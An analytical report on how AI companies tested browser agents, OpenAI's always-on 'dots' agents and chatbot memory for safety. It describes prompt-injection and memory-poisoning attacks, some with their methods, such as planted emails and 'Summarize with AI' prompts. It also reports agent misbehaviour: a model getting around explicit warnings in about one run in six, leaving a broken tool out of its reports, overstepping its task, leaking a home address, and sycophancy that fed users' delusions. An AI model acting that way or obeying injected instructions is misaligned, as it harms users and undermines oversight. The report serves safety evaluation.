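By November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reported a rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also loosened some restrictions. Claude could open financial sites if the user gave permission, and the side panel in Cowork, Anthropic's app for office tasks, approved actions automatically by default. In that mode, which had been an experimental setting with less protection in 2025, software checks each action for danger and stops only if something looks unsafe. Anthropic still advises against using the extension for financial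 accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, which rules out much of what an assistant would be useful for.

### Atlas and Google's computer use

In October 2025, OpenAI followed with Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI treats prompt injection as a persistent problem, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that such attacks may never be fully preventable. The centre advised organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage.

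If OpenAI and the centre are right, a company can't wait for a perfect defence before it releases a browser agent. It has to choose an acceptable failure rate or restrict what the agent can reach. Restrictions are easier for outsiders to check, but they make the product less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to prefer a better filter.

Google began with a specialised model for developers. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced a public preview on 7 October 2025, when Google's own teams were already using the model to test software. It worked best in browsers, and Google hadn't yet optimised it to control a desktop computer. A separate safety service checked each action before the model took it. The model asked for confirmation before certain steps, such as a purchase, and developers could require it for others.

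On 24 June, Quiros (2026) announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that computer use was now part of a general model and also worked on desktops. Google had trained the model to resist prompt injection and offered businesses two further, optional safeguards. One required the user's confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stopped a task when it detected an injection. A developer who left them off would have a faster agent, but the people whose data it handled might never know the safeguards were off.

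*Gemini Computer Use Is Generally Available* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that Google's changelog dates the general availability of Gemini's computer use feature for developers to 30 October 2026. The developer's code still has to handle the model's confirmation requests, and Google tells developers to run the agent in a sandbox. On 19 November, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced that the Gemini app for Mac could operate apps and websites, which gave ordinary users a version of the feature. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the June 2026 one gives an attack success rate, so these launches provide no figure to compare with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

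### Why the attack rates can't be ranked

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their products differently, so the attack success rates of 11.2% for Claude in Chrome and 23% for Operator don't show that Claude in Chrome was twice as safe. OpenAI chose attacks that had worked on earlier versions of its model and left out the monitor, both of which raise the rate. Anthropic used its own attacks, included its safeguards and removed most of the user's confirmations. The ChatGPT agent figures cover only the model, and they range from 0.5% to 33% depending on the attack.

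Anthropic's own figures can't be compared directly either, because the 11.2% came from a set of 123 cases and the 1% came from an attacker that could adapt and try again. If the 1% refers to single attempts and they are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. At 0.08%, the same calculation gives about 8%. Anthropic also tested its original launch configuration against the newer attacker, and that comparison showed a large improvement too, so the risk did fall, but dividing 11.2 by 0.08 doesn't measure by how much.

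The most recent figure for any of these products is Anthropic's rate of less than 0.08%, from a help page current in November 2026. It covers one model and attack techniques Anthropic already knew about.

| Launch | Date | Access | Review reported | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | October 2024 | Public beta for developers | Remained at AI Safety Level 2 | None in the announcement |
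| Operator | January 2025 | Research preview for US Pro subscribers | Low risk in new biology and autonomy tests; outside red-teaming | 62% without safeguards, 23% with model safeguards; monitor not included |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers | Treated as High in biology; outside red-teaming | 0.5% to 33%, model only |
| Claude for Chrome pilot | August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Red-teaming with 123 cases | 23.6% before new safeguards, 11.2% after; autonomous mode |
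| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 2025 | Public preview for developers | Safety training and a system card | None in the announcement |
| Claude in Chrome beta | November 2025 | All Max subscribers, then all paid plans in December | Automated adaptive attacks and human red-teaming | About 1% with Opus 4.5 |
| Computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026; the tool became generally available on 30 October | Developers and businesses | Training against injection | None in the June announcement |
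| Claude in Chrome, current version | November 2026 | All paid plans | Continuing red-teaming | Below 0.08% with Opus 4.8 |

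## What testing did always-on agents get in 2026?

Many of the safeguards on early browser agents relied on somebody being at the screen to approve a purchase or notice a mistake. An always-on agent may work while its user is asleep, so safety depends more on the model and the automatic checks around it. OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026 and published its safety tests the same day. No simulated attacker hijacked a dot by email in those tests. However, dots overstepped the limits of their work more often when they had more tasks, and OpenAI launched them with some known weaknesses.

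### What a dot does

Each dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, has its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and users can give it access to their own laptops. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software among its uses.

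The user gives goals to a dot and leaves many of the steps to it. In an example from OpenAI that TechSpot repeats, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to send an invoice. It prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. A chatbot would have written the same invoice only if he had asked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the technical change as fairly small. Agents could already work for long periods and pass parts of a job to other agents. The change adds a time budget, a setting that guides how long a dot keeps working.

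Running a dot on Astra still carries more risk than either does alone. A dot can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages, which are the three elements of the lethal trifecta. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity four weeks earlier. Anyone who hijacked a dot would control an agent with exceptional hacking skills and access to the user's accounts.

### Ratings carried over from the model

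OpenAI published the dots results as an appendix to Astra's system card. It carried over the model's existing dangerous-capability ratings (Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons) and referred readers to the original tests.

In cybersecurity this makes little difference, because Critical is the top level. In biology there is still a level above High. Astra had not reached the Critical threshold on any of OpenAI's four tests. Its closest result was on a protein-prediction test, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. More working time might narrow such gaps, as the UK's AI Security Institute found for hacking tasks. But dots may add little if OpenAI's original tests already gave Astra long runs and good tools, as its framework intends.

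The appendix doesn't cover OpenAI's third area, AI that speeds up AI research. This is surprising because the product can work for long stretches and direct other agents.

### Fifty thousand emails

An assistant that watches an inbox will eventually read something malicious. To test how a dot would respond, OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming agent, to write emails with realistic senders, designed to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. GPT-Red had information that an attacker would normally have to guess, including the dot's confirmation policy and the specifications of its tools.

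In the first version of the test, each run sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 334 harmless and 166 attacks. OpenAI completed 100 valid runs, with 16,600 attack emails, and recorded no successful attack. In the runs that staff inspected, the dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, did not take the risky action, and notified or asked the user.

In the second version, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time. After each failure, it rewrote the email based on the dot's reply and use of tools. Every new draft went to a dot that hadn't seen the earlier ones, so previous attempts couldn't make it more cautious. GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, about 26 per chain, and none succeeded.

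This is a strong result. Fourteen months earlier, as many as a third of the attacks in one category succeeded against OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, though those attacks were different and the test left out the product's other protections.

However, the choice of attacker may have helped, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra to resist injections. Astra may therefore resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those of a person who thinks differently. In a broader GPT-Red test of Astra, 99.79% of attempts to plant instructions in outside content failed. At that rate, about 35 of the 16,600 emails in the inbox test would have worked. Either the emails were easier to resist or the dots' confirmation policy stopped attacks that the model alone would have let through.

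### How much zero successes can show

A test with no failures still leaves some risk unexcluded. By the earlier formula for repeated attacks, n independent trials with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

The upper bound is about 3% per run if each run of 500 emails counts as one trial (n = 100), or about 0.02% per email if each attack email counts as one (n = 16,600). Only the first bound is defensible, because the emails within a run weren't independent. The same dot read all 166 attacks with the same settings, and a crude scam early in the run may have made it more cautious about the next email. Separate runs are closer to independent, although they all used the same attacker.

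The two figures imply the same risk for a full run, because 166 attacks at 0.02% each also give a risk of about 3%. They imply different risks for a different number of emails. Suppose that 3% of users have settings that let any such attack through and everyone else is safe. A test of 100 users would still have about a 5% chance of finding no successful attack. A randomly chosen user who received one malicious email would face a 3% risk, about 150 times the per-email figure. For a user who received 1,660 attacks, the per-email figure would give a risk of about 26%, but the true risk would still be 3%.

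The attempts in the second test were also not independent, because GPT-Red built each email from the one before. Treating all 2,638 as independent gives a bound of about 0.11%, but the safer figure is again about 3%, this time per chain of emails.

The true risk may be far below these bounds, which OpenAI could have tightened with more runs. About 3,000 clean runs would have lowered the bound to 0.1% per run. Because the attacker and the emails were both automated, the main obstacle would have been the cost of computing.

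### What human attackers found

OpenAI also had internal and external red-teamers attack dots in realistic workplaces filled with made-up data. The testers tried email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, often posing as a colleague, a marketplace website or another automated agent. OpenAI reports that dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden instructions and generally didn't send data to outside domains. Several testers tried to move data from an openai.com address to a Gmail address or to add outsiders to internal meetings, and every attempt failed.

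The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and decided when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. The new policy worked in those scenarios, even when the user had told the dot never to ask for permission.

Some vulnerabilities remained. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so readers can't calculate a failure rate for the human testing as they can for the email tests. The human testing was still valuable because the testers found problems that needed fixing, while the published email tests recorded none.

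### Warnings and simulated deadlines

OpenAI tested whether Astra would be more inclined to look for a way around an obstacle if it had plenty of time. The company gave the model time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year, a simulated clock, and a way to wait.

In one test, a warning prohibited an action, and OpenAI counted how often Astra tried to get around the warning. In another, the search tool didn't work, and OpenAI counted how often Astra didn't mention this in its final answer.

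| Simulated time budget | Tried to get around a warning | Didn't mention the broken search tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| One year | 15.0% | 2.5% |

OpenAI concluded that the time budget had no meaningful effect on whether Astra respected warnings, and the figures support this. However, Astra tried to get around an explicit prohibition in roughly one run in six, whatever the deadline. OpenAI points out that the test mostly involves low stakes and leaves out outer protections that would plausibly stop many of these attempts. The runs also used the model without the dots harness, so a dot with its own confirmation policy might behave better.

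Astra did much better when a second model enforced the rule. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a separate model checks certain commands and blocks the unsafe ones. Astra never completed a blocked action at any of the four time budgets, and OpenAI saw similar results with the dots harness. Astra also did not try a forbidden shortcut in a test that placed one beside a very hard hacking problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 59.6% of cases in a version of that test.

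The simulated year was a poor substitute for a real one because Astra could wait for months on the simulated clock without accumulating months of email, saved notes and half-forgotten instructions. OpenAI also noticed that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks under the one-year budget, so the slightly lower figure for ignored warnings may only reflect that it was doing less.

Models can also behave differently when they identify a task as a possible test. When OpenAI replayed about 50,000 internal coding tasks with Astra, its reasoning showed signs of identifying a possible test in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% when several models originally did the work. The rate for dots could differ. In a correction to the system card on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

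### Office work, other agents and false hints

OpenAI ran three more tests with the dots harness itself. The first used simulated offices and cases that OpenAI picked because they were likely to cause trouble. Dots showed severe misalignment, meaning seriously harmful actions against the user's wishes, in 0.84% of cases. Astra's rate in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was about the same. The rate in everyday use should be lower because the test cases were unusually hard.

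In the second test, a dot would come across a message board while browsing, where other agents asked it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Dots never engaged with the board. When OpenAI tested Astra outside dots, the model tried to communicate in 27% of the runs in which it found the board, but it never carried out the forbidden actions. The difference is probably due to a rule in the dots' confirmation policy that restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

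The third test dealt with a problem specific to agents that start their own work. OpenAI sent dots notifications that encouraged them to draw an unsupported conclusion or do something inappropriate. For example, a notification might wrongly suggest that a supplier was still waiting for payment. The dots were supposed to check the evidence and stay within their authority, and OpenAI recorded no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. The same calculation as before gives an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of misaligned behaviour per task.

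### When permissions change

People will often change an always-on agent's assignment while it is working, which rarely happens when they ask a chatbot for a summary. A manager might approve a mailing on Monday and withdraw the approval on Tuesday, after the agent has sent half of it.

OpenAI wrote a new test in which conditions changed partway through a single task, such as the dot's permission or the scope of what it could do. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 with an explicit change in permission. OpenAI considered the limits of the task somewhat ambiguous in the four episodes they failed.

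The perfect score on explicit changes is encouraging, but it comes from only 17 episodes. If dots missed one such change in ten, they would still pass all of these episodes about 17% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 16%.

### More tasks, more overstepping

OpenAI's least reassuring result came from a test of consecutive tasks. In each episode, the dot completed a first task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task. Its authority often changed between tasks, and the user didn't always say so. The dot had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

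OpenAI found no severe breaches, such as a serious leak or a large loss, but it did find moderate violations, in which the dot exceeded its task with limited consequences. For example, a dot might carry information from one job into an unrelated one, or edit a shared document without being asked. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the seven-task episodes and 19.7% of the twelve-task episodes.

Some increase is inevitable, because more tasks mean more chances to go wrong. To see how much, suppose that every task carries the same independent risk r. The chance of getting through seven tasks without a violation is then (1 − r)^7. OpenAI's result puts this at 91.4%, which makes r about 1.3%. Over twelve tasks, the chance of at least one violation would be

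1 − 0.914^(12/7), or about 14%.

The observed 19.7% is more than five points higher. One possible explanation is that each new task adds to the old material that the dot could misuse. Seven tasks form 21 pairs and twelve form 66. If all the risk came from carrying something from an earlier task into a later one, and each pair were equally risky, the expected figure for twelve tasks would be about 25%. The observed figure is between the two models' predictions, as it might be if some violations came from single tasks and others from mixing tasks up.

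Chance might also explain the gap, and OpenAI gives no sample sizes in its discussion of the result. A gap this large between the prediction and the result would be unremarkable with 100 episodes of each length, but hard to attribute to chance with 1,000. The number of violations matters for users in either case, but only the larger sample would show that the risk per task rises.

A dot that works every day will soon do more than twelve tasks. Even at a constant 1.3% per task, the chance of at least one moderate violation in 100 tasks would be about 72%. Ordinary tasks should be safer than the tested ones, since OpenAI designed the episodes to test unclear boundaries. The company also found that setting an explicit reasoning budget, which controls how much reasoning the model does, improved results in the twelve-task episodes but made little difference in the seven-task ones.

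### Why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards for dots, and the appendix summarises it. According to OpenAI, the report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The company therefore followed the main steps of its framework for this feature, even though the underlying model had been through the process weeks earlier. The appendix reports that monitoring was imperfect but worked about as well for dots as for Astra in other settings.

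OpenAI argued that launch was appropriate because the weaknesses red-teamers had found were hard to exploit. The attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. Many were also difficult to reproduce. The company promised to keep fixing problems after launch.

The argument is reasonable for a targeted attack on one person, which may not be worth a criminal's time. It is weaker for permissive instructions, because people want an always-on agent so they don't have to supervise it, and some will tell it to handle everything. Poor reproducibility is also less reassuring once a criminal can send the same attack to a million dots.

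OpenAI did not name a failure rate that would have stopped the launch. Outsiders can see the results the company accepted, but they can't tell how much worse those results would have had to be to prevent the release.

### What a dot may do unasked

OpenAI put its strictest limits on work that nobody has requested. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that a dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but this research is read-only. TechSpot adds that the research tools can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser.

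The bans on sending messages and controlling a browser break the lethal trifecta during background research by removing the easiest ways to send data out. The browser ban matters as much as the messaging ban because, in the 2023 plugin attack, opening a web address was enough to leak an email. The protection doesn't last for the whole job, since a dot misled by a malicious email during research may later propose a harmful action using tools that can write and send.

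Follow-up actions therefore go through separate checks. The user must approve purchases, and only the user can change a password. OpenAI also trained dots not to transfer money between accounts, according to *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (Wright, 2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let users set their preferences for what a dot may do.

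For the separate checks, OpenAI adapted auto-review and tested it on records from its own employees' dots. OpenAI edited those records to create 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, including data disclosure, destructive actions and spending. Some edits removed the part of a message where the user had given permission. The reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 real requests to see how often the reviewer would block legitimate work, since users may switch off or ignore a check that constantly interrupts them.

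These limits are promised safeguards, so a dot would cross a safety line if it sent an email during background research or bought something without approval.

### Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse, an always-on personal agent, to the general public about three weeks before OpenAI released dots. Wright reports that Muse quickly reached the top of the App Store's list of free apps in the United States. Like dots, Muse works on a virtual computer in the cloud and learns about its user over time.

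The news reports on Muse describe how it behaved in use, so they can't be used to compare it with dots test by test. In the most serious incident, Muse reportedly gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without the user's permission and, according to TechSpot, invited the stranger there.

Muse appears to have misjudged what it was allowed to share, and nothing in these accounts suggests a prompt injection. A buyer often does need an address to collect something, but a human assistant who knew the seller would probably have asked him first. A test of malicious emails wouldn't necessarily reveal this kind of error. OpenAI's most relevant evidence comes from the auto-review test, where unclear permission was the hardest category, and from the red-teaming that exposed weak handling of sensitive information.

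One leaked address comes nowhere near the thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework, though the harm to the person living there could still be serious.

After employees raised privacy concerns, Meta also ended an internal experiment in which human contractors handled calls for its Muse agent. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly, and was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. A website can thus restrict actions that an always-on agent's developer and user have both allowed.

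### Reception and wider access

When OpenAI launched dots, Wright thought the company was using cuddly characters to soften the image of agents that had recently broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. TechSpot questioned the timing, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns only a day earlier. Both wrote before many users could have discovered problems. Two months later, in *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) described the reception as generally positive and wrote that dots had won her over despite her long-standing doubts about agents.

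OpenAI at first limited dots mainly to its more expensive plans. Chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people used them. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to Europe. It said more efficient models had made the wider access possible. It also said regulatory approvals had delayed the European launch, though the EU's AI Act doesn't itself require approval before such a launch.

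The December update also lets dots sign in to websites through a password manager, and lets Plus users in the United States approve purchases through a feature called Wallet. A new activity view lets users watch, redirect or stop background work, which partly makes up for their not being present while dots work.

OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so a user can forward a message and ask for help with it. If the address accepts mail from anyone, an attacker can write to the dot directly. OpenAI could prevent this by accepting mail only from the user and approved contacts, although a user might still unknowingly forward a malicious message.

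## How were memory features reviewed, and what did they change?

Chatbots began learning about their users over time more than two years before always-on agents did. OpenAI and Google added memory to their chatbots in 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2025. OpenAI's 2024 announcement and Anthropic's and Google's 2025 announcements include no safety test results, and only Anthropic's describes tests aimed at memory. Outside researchers have since found that memory can preserve an attacker's instructions and make a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

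### How product memory works

A chatbot can remember a user because its harness stores text about that person and adds some of it to the model's input in later conversations.

The simplest kind of memory is a saved note, a short fact such as "has a toddler who loves jellyfish". The user can ask for a note, or the chatbot can write one itself. A product can also search past chats for passages relevant to a new question. In a third design, a model reads many chats in the background and writes and updates a profile of the user. Some products also keep a separate memory for each project, so details about one client don't turn up in work for another.

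The design affects what can go wrong. A user can easily check and delete a note, but a profile blends many conversations, so it may be hard to find out which one produced a mistake. A search can miss a relevant memory. If the harness instead adds every memory to every conversation, it avoids this problem but also gives the model a lot of irrelevant information.

### The launches and their published tests

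OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was working to reduce biases and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. The announcement reports no safety test results. In September 2024, OpenAI extended memory to free and paid users. Because of feedback from the trial, it had added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT updated a memory.

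The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began drawing on all of a paying user's past chats. The closest thing to an official announcement that Willison could find was a post on X. OpenAI also added a short update to its 2024 post, again without test results. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025.

In June 2026, OpenAI launched a new version of ChatGPT's memory built on "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from past chats. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives OpenAI's internal scores for two measures of usefulness. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

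Anthropic started more cautiously. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Claude could recall past chats on request from August 2025, and a month later it began remembering automatically for business customers. Anthropic kept each project's memory separate and called this a safety guardrail. Before extending the feature to individual subscribers on 23 October, Anthropic tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help users get around its safeguards. *Bringing memory to Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that these tests found problems and that the company adjusted the feature. The tests covered the right risks, but Anthropic published neither the results nor the adjustments, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were or whether the changes worked.

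Hyrax, a software vendor, reports in its blog post *Claude Unified Memory Changes What Your Agents Actually Know* (2026) that on 25 August 2026 Anthropic merged the memories of Claude's chat and Cowork products and turned the merged memory on by default for individual users. As a result, a remark in a casual chat can influence an agent that does office work.

Google first gave Gemini a form of memory in November 2024, for paying subscribers. From August 2025, Gemini could also draw on past chats, at first in selected countries. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* says the setting was on by default and mentions no safety testing.

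### Planted memories

Memory can make the effects of a single prompt injection last. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user likes to forward invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that saves the false preference might forward every invoice from then on.

Businesses already attempt a milder version. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant recommendations in people's assistants. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opened the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and free tools made the trick easy to copy. Microsoft's figures count only attempts, because it gives no success rate and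 says results varied between assistants and over time.

The best measurements come from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, who hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings. Their attack has to succeed three times. The assistant must write the false memory, the harness must retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model must act on it. If the chances of these steps are w, r and u, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of the whole attack is

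w × r × u.

When GPT-5.5 was tested with planted memories meant to change how it talks to the user, the three rates were 99.8%, 92% and 54% if the later question was related to the memory. Multiplied together, they give an overall rate of about 50%. When the question was unrelated, the harness retrieved the memory only 6% of the time, and the model never acted on it in the tests. A planted preference for a brand of drink is therefore a problem mainly when the user asks a related question, such as which drink to buy.

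Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false memories best, saving 64.2% of those about conversation but only 6.5% of those meant to change what an agent does. The harness also affected the results, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in harnesses modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 attacks on the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved 24 of the 25 false memories. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so 96% isn't the success rate of a typical attack, but the trial confirms that the laboratory results carry over to real products.

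Defences worked unevenly across models, so a company can't assume that a defence tested on one will protect another. With carefully optimised instructions to distrust outside documents, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false memories about conversation instead of 95%. An attack adapted to those instructions raised the rate to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini saved none under the same defence, even against the adapted attack.

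*MemoryDojo* compares five memory systems over 155 series of tasks, and none was immune to attack. It also finds that an agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, creating a second memory with the same instruction that would remain after the original was deleted. Another benchmark, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), reports that attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average across two agents, and more often against agents that read and write memory more freely. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

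### Leakage between contexts

Memory can also cause problems without an attacker. If a user once asked about bankruptcy, the model might later put a joke about debt in a toast they request for a colleague's wedding.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions where some stored memories belonged to an unrelated part of the user's life. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. When the researchers swapped in memories from other test cases, failures fell by a factor of two to twelve, so most of the failures came from the specific memories in each case.

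These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. If the replies were independent, a model with a 22% chance of giving a bad reply would fail about 53% of the cases (1 − 0.78^3).

Stricter retrieval reduces leakage but also makes memory less useful. When the researchers let through only memories that closely matched the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97% of the cases that called for one, up from 20%. A company could therefore report an excellent safety score for a memory feature that makes little use of stored memories.

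### Flattery that grows with personal context

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied it using real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a study chatbot an average of about 90 everyday questions each. The researchers turned each student's chats into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user was at fault.

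| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

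In three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that much of this effect came from the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile. If so, a company could fix part of the problem by rewording one prompt. The result for GPT-5.1 is also encouraging, though the study was small, with ten dilemmas and 38 students.

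Users are often right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta counted only agreement that the facts didn't support. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and tested 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

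Someone else's profile made little difference to agreement, and a long stretch of unrelated maths and science slightly reduced it. The increase therefore came from personal information that fitted the user rather than from extra text alone. Placing 32,000 tokens of maths and science between the profile and the message cut the profile's effect by nearly half.

The way a product stores memories can make this worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception and later asked the model a related question. It measured how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it was given the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it was given only what Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted. On science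 questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the assistant's pushback made little difference to the rate. When the user had admitted the mistake, however, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the admission came from the user and went into memory.

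Willison had welcomed the fact that ChatGPT's memory left out the chatbot's own replies, because this made errors in one chat less likely to carry over to the next. But the omission could also remove the chatbot's corrections. Bensal and colleagues found that sycophancy fell and factual recall didn't get worse when they included the assistant's replies in another system, though they didn't test ChatGPT's memory.

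### Delusion and dependence

There is much less evidence that memory feeds delusions or makes people dependent on a chatbot. Jain and colleagues cite two cases involving ChatGPT. One man became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. ChatGPT told another user, a psychiatric patient, that he could fly from a 19-storey building if he believed hard enough. Neither case isolates the effect of memory. A single long conversation can build up plenty of personal context without any stored notes.

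The mechanism is still plausible. Someone who starts a new chat without memory gets a fresh opinion, but if a saved profile records that they believe they are a genius, the model will see that in the new chat too. In *PersistBench*, sycophancy was most common when the question invited the model to confirm the user's view of themselves. But the experiments measured what models wrote and didn't track what happened to people afterwards.

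A company could learn more by giving memory to a random half of new users and comparing the two groups after several months. OpenAI's limited trial in 2024 was a chance to make this kind of comparison, though the company said the trial's purpose was to learn how useful memory was. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't cover such harms, so catching them depends on ordinary product reviews.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

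One of those reviews failed two weeks after ChatGPT gained access to all of a user's past chats, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

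OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains the model by having it write several replies to a prompt, scoring them on qualities such as accuracy and safety, and adjusting the model to favour high-scoring replies. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check.

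The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The later studies make a broader effect more likely, though they can't show how much memory contributed to this failure.

OpenAI could have caught the problem at several points in its review. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt"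 slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this update in particular because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could clearly see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for roughly five days.

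OpenAI responded by making behaviour problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to explain known limitations when it announces updates, even small ones.

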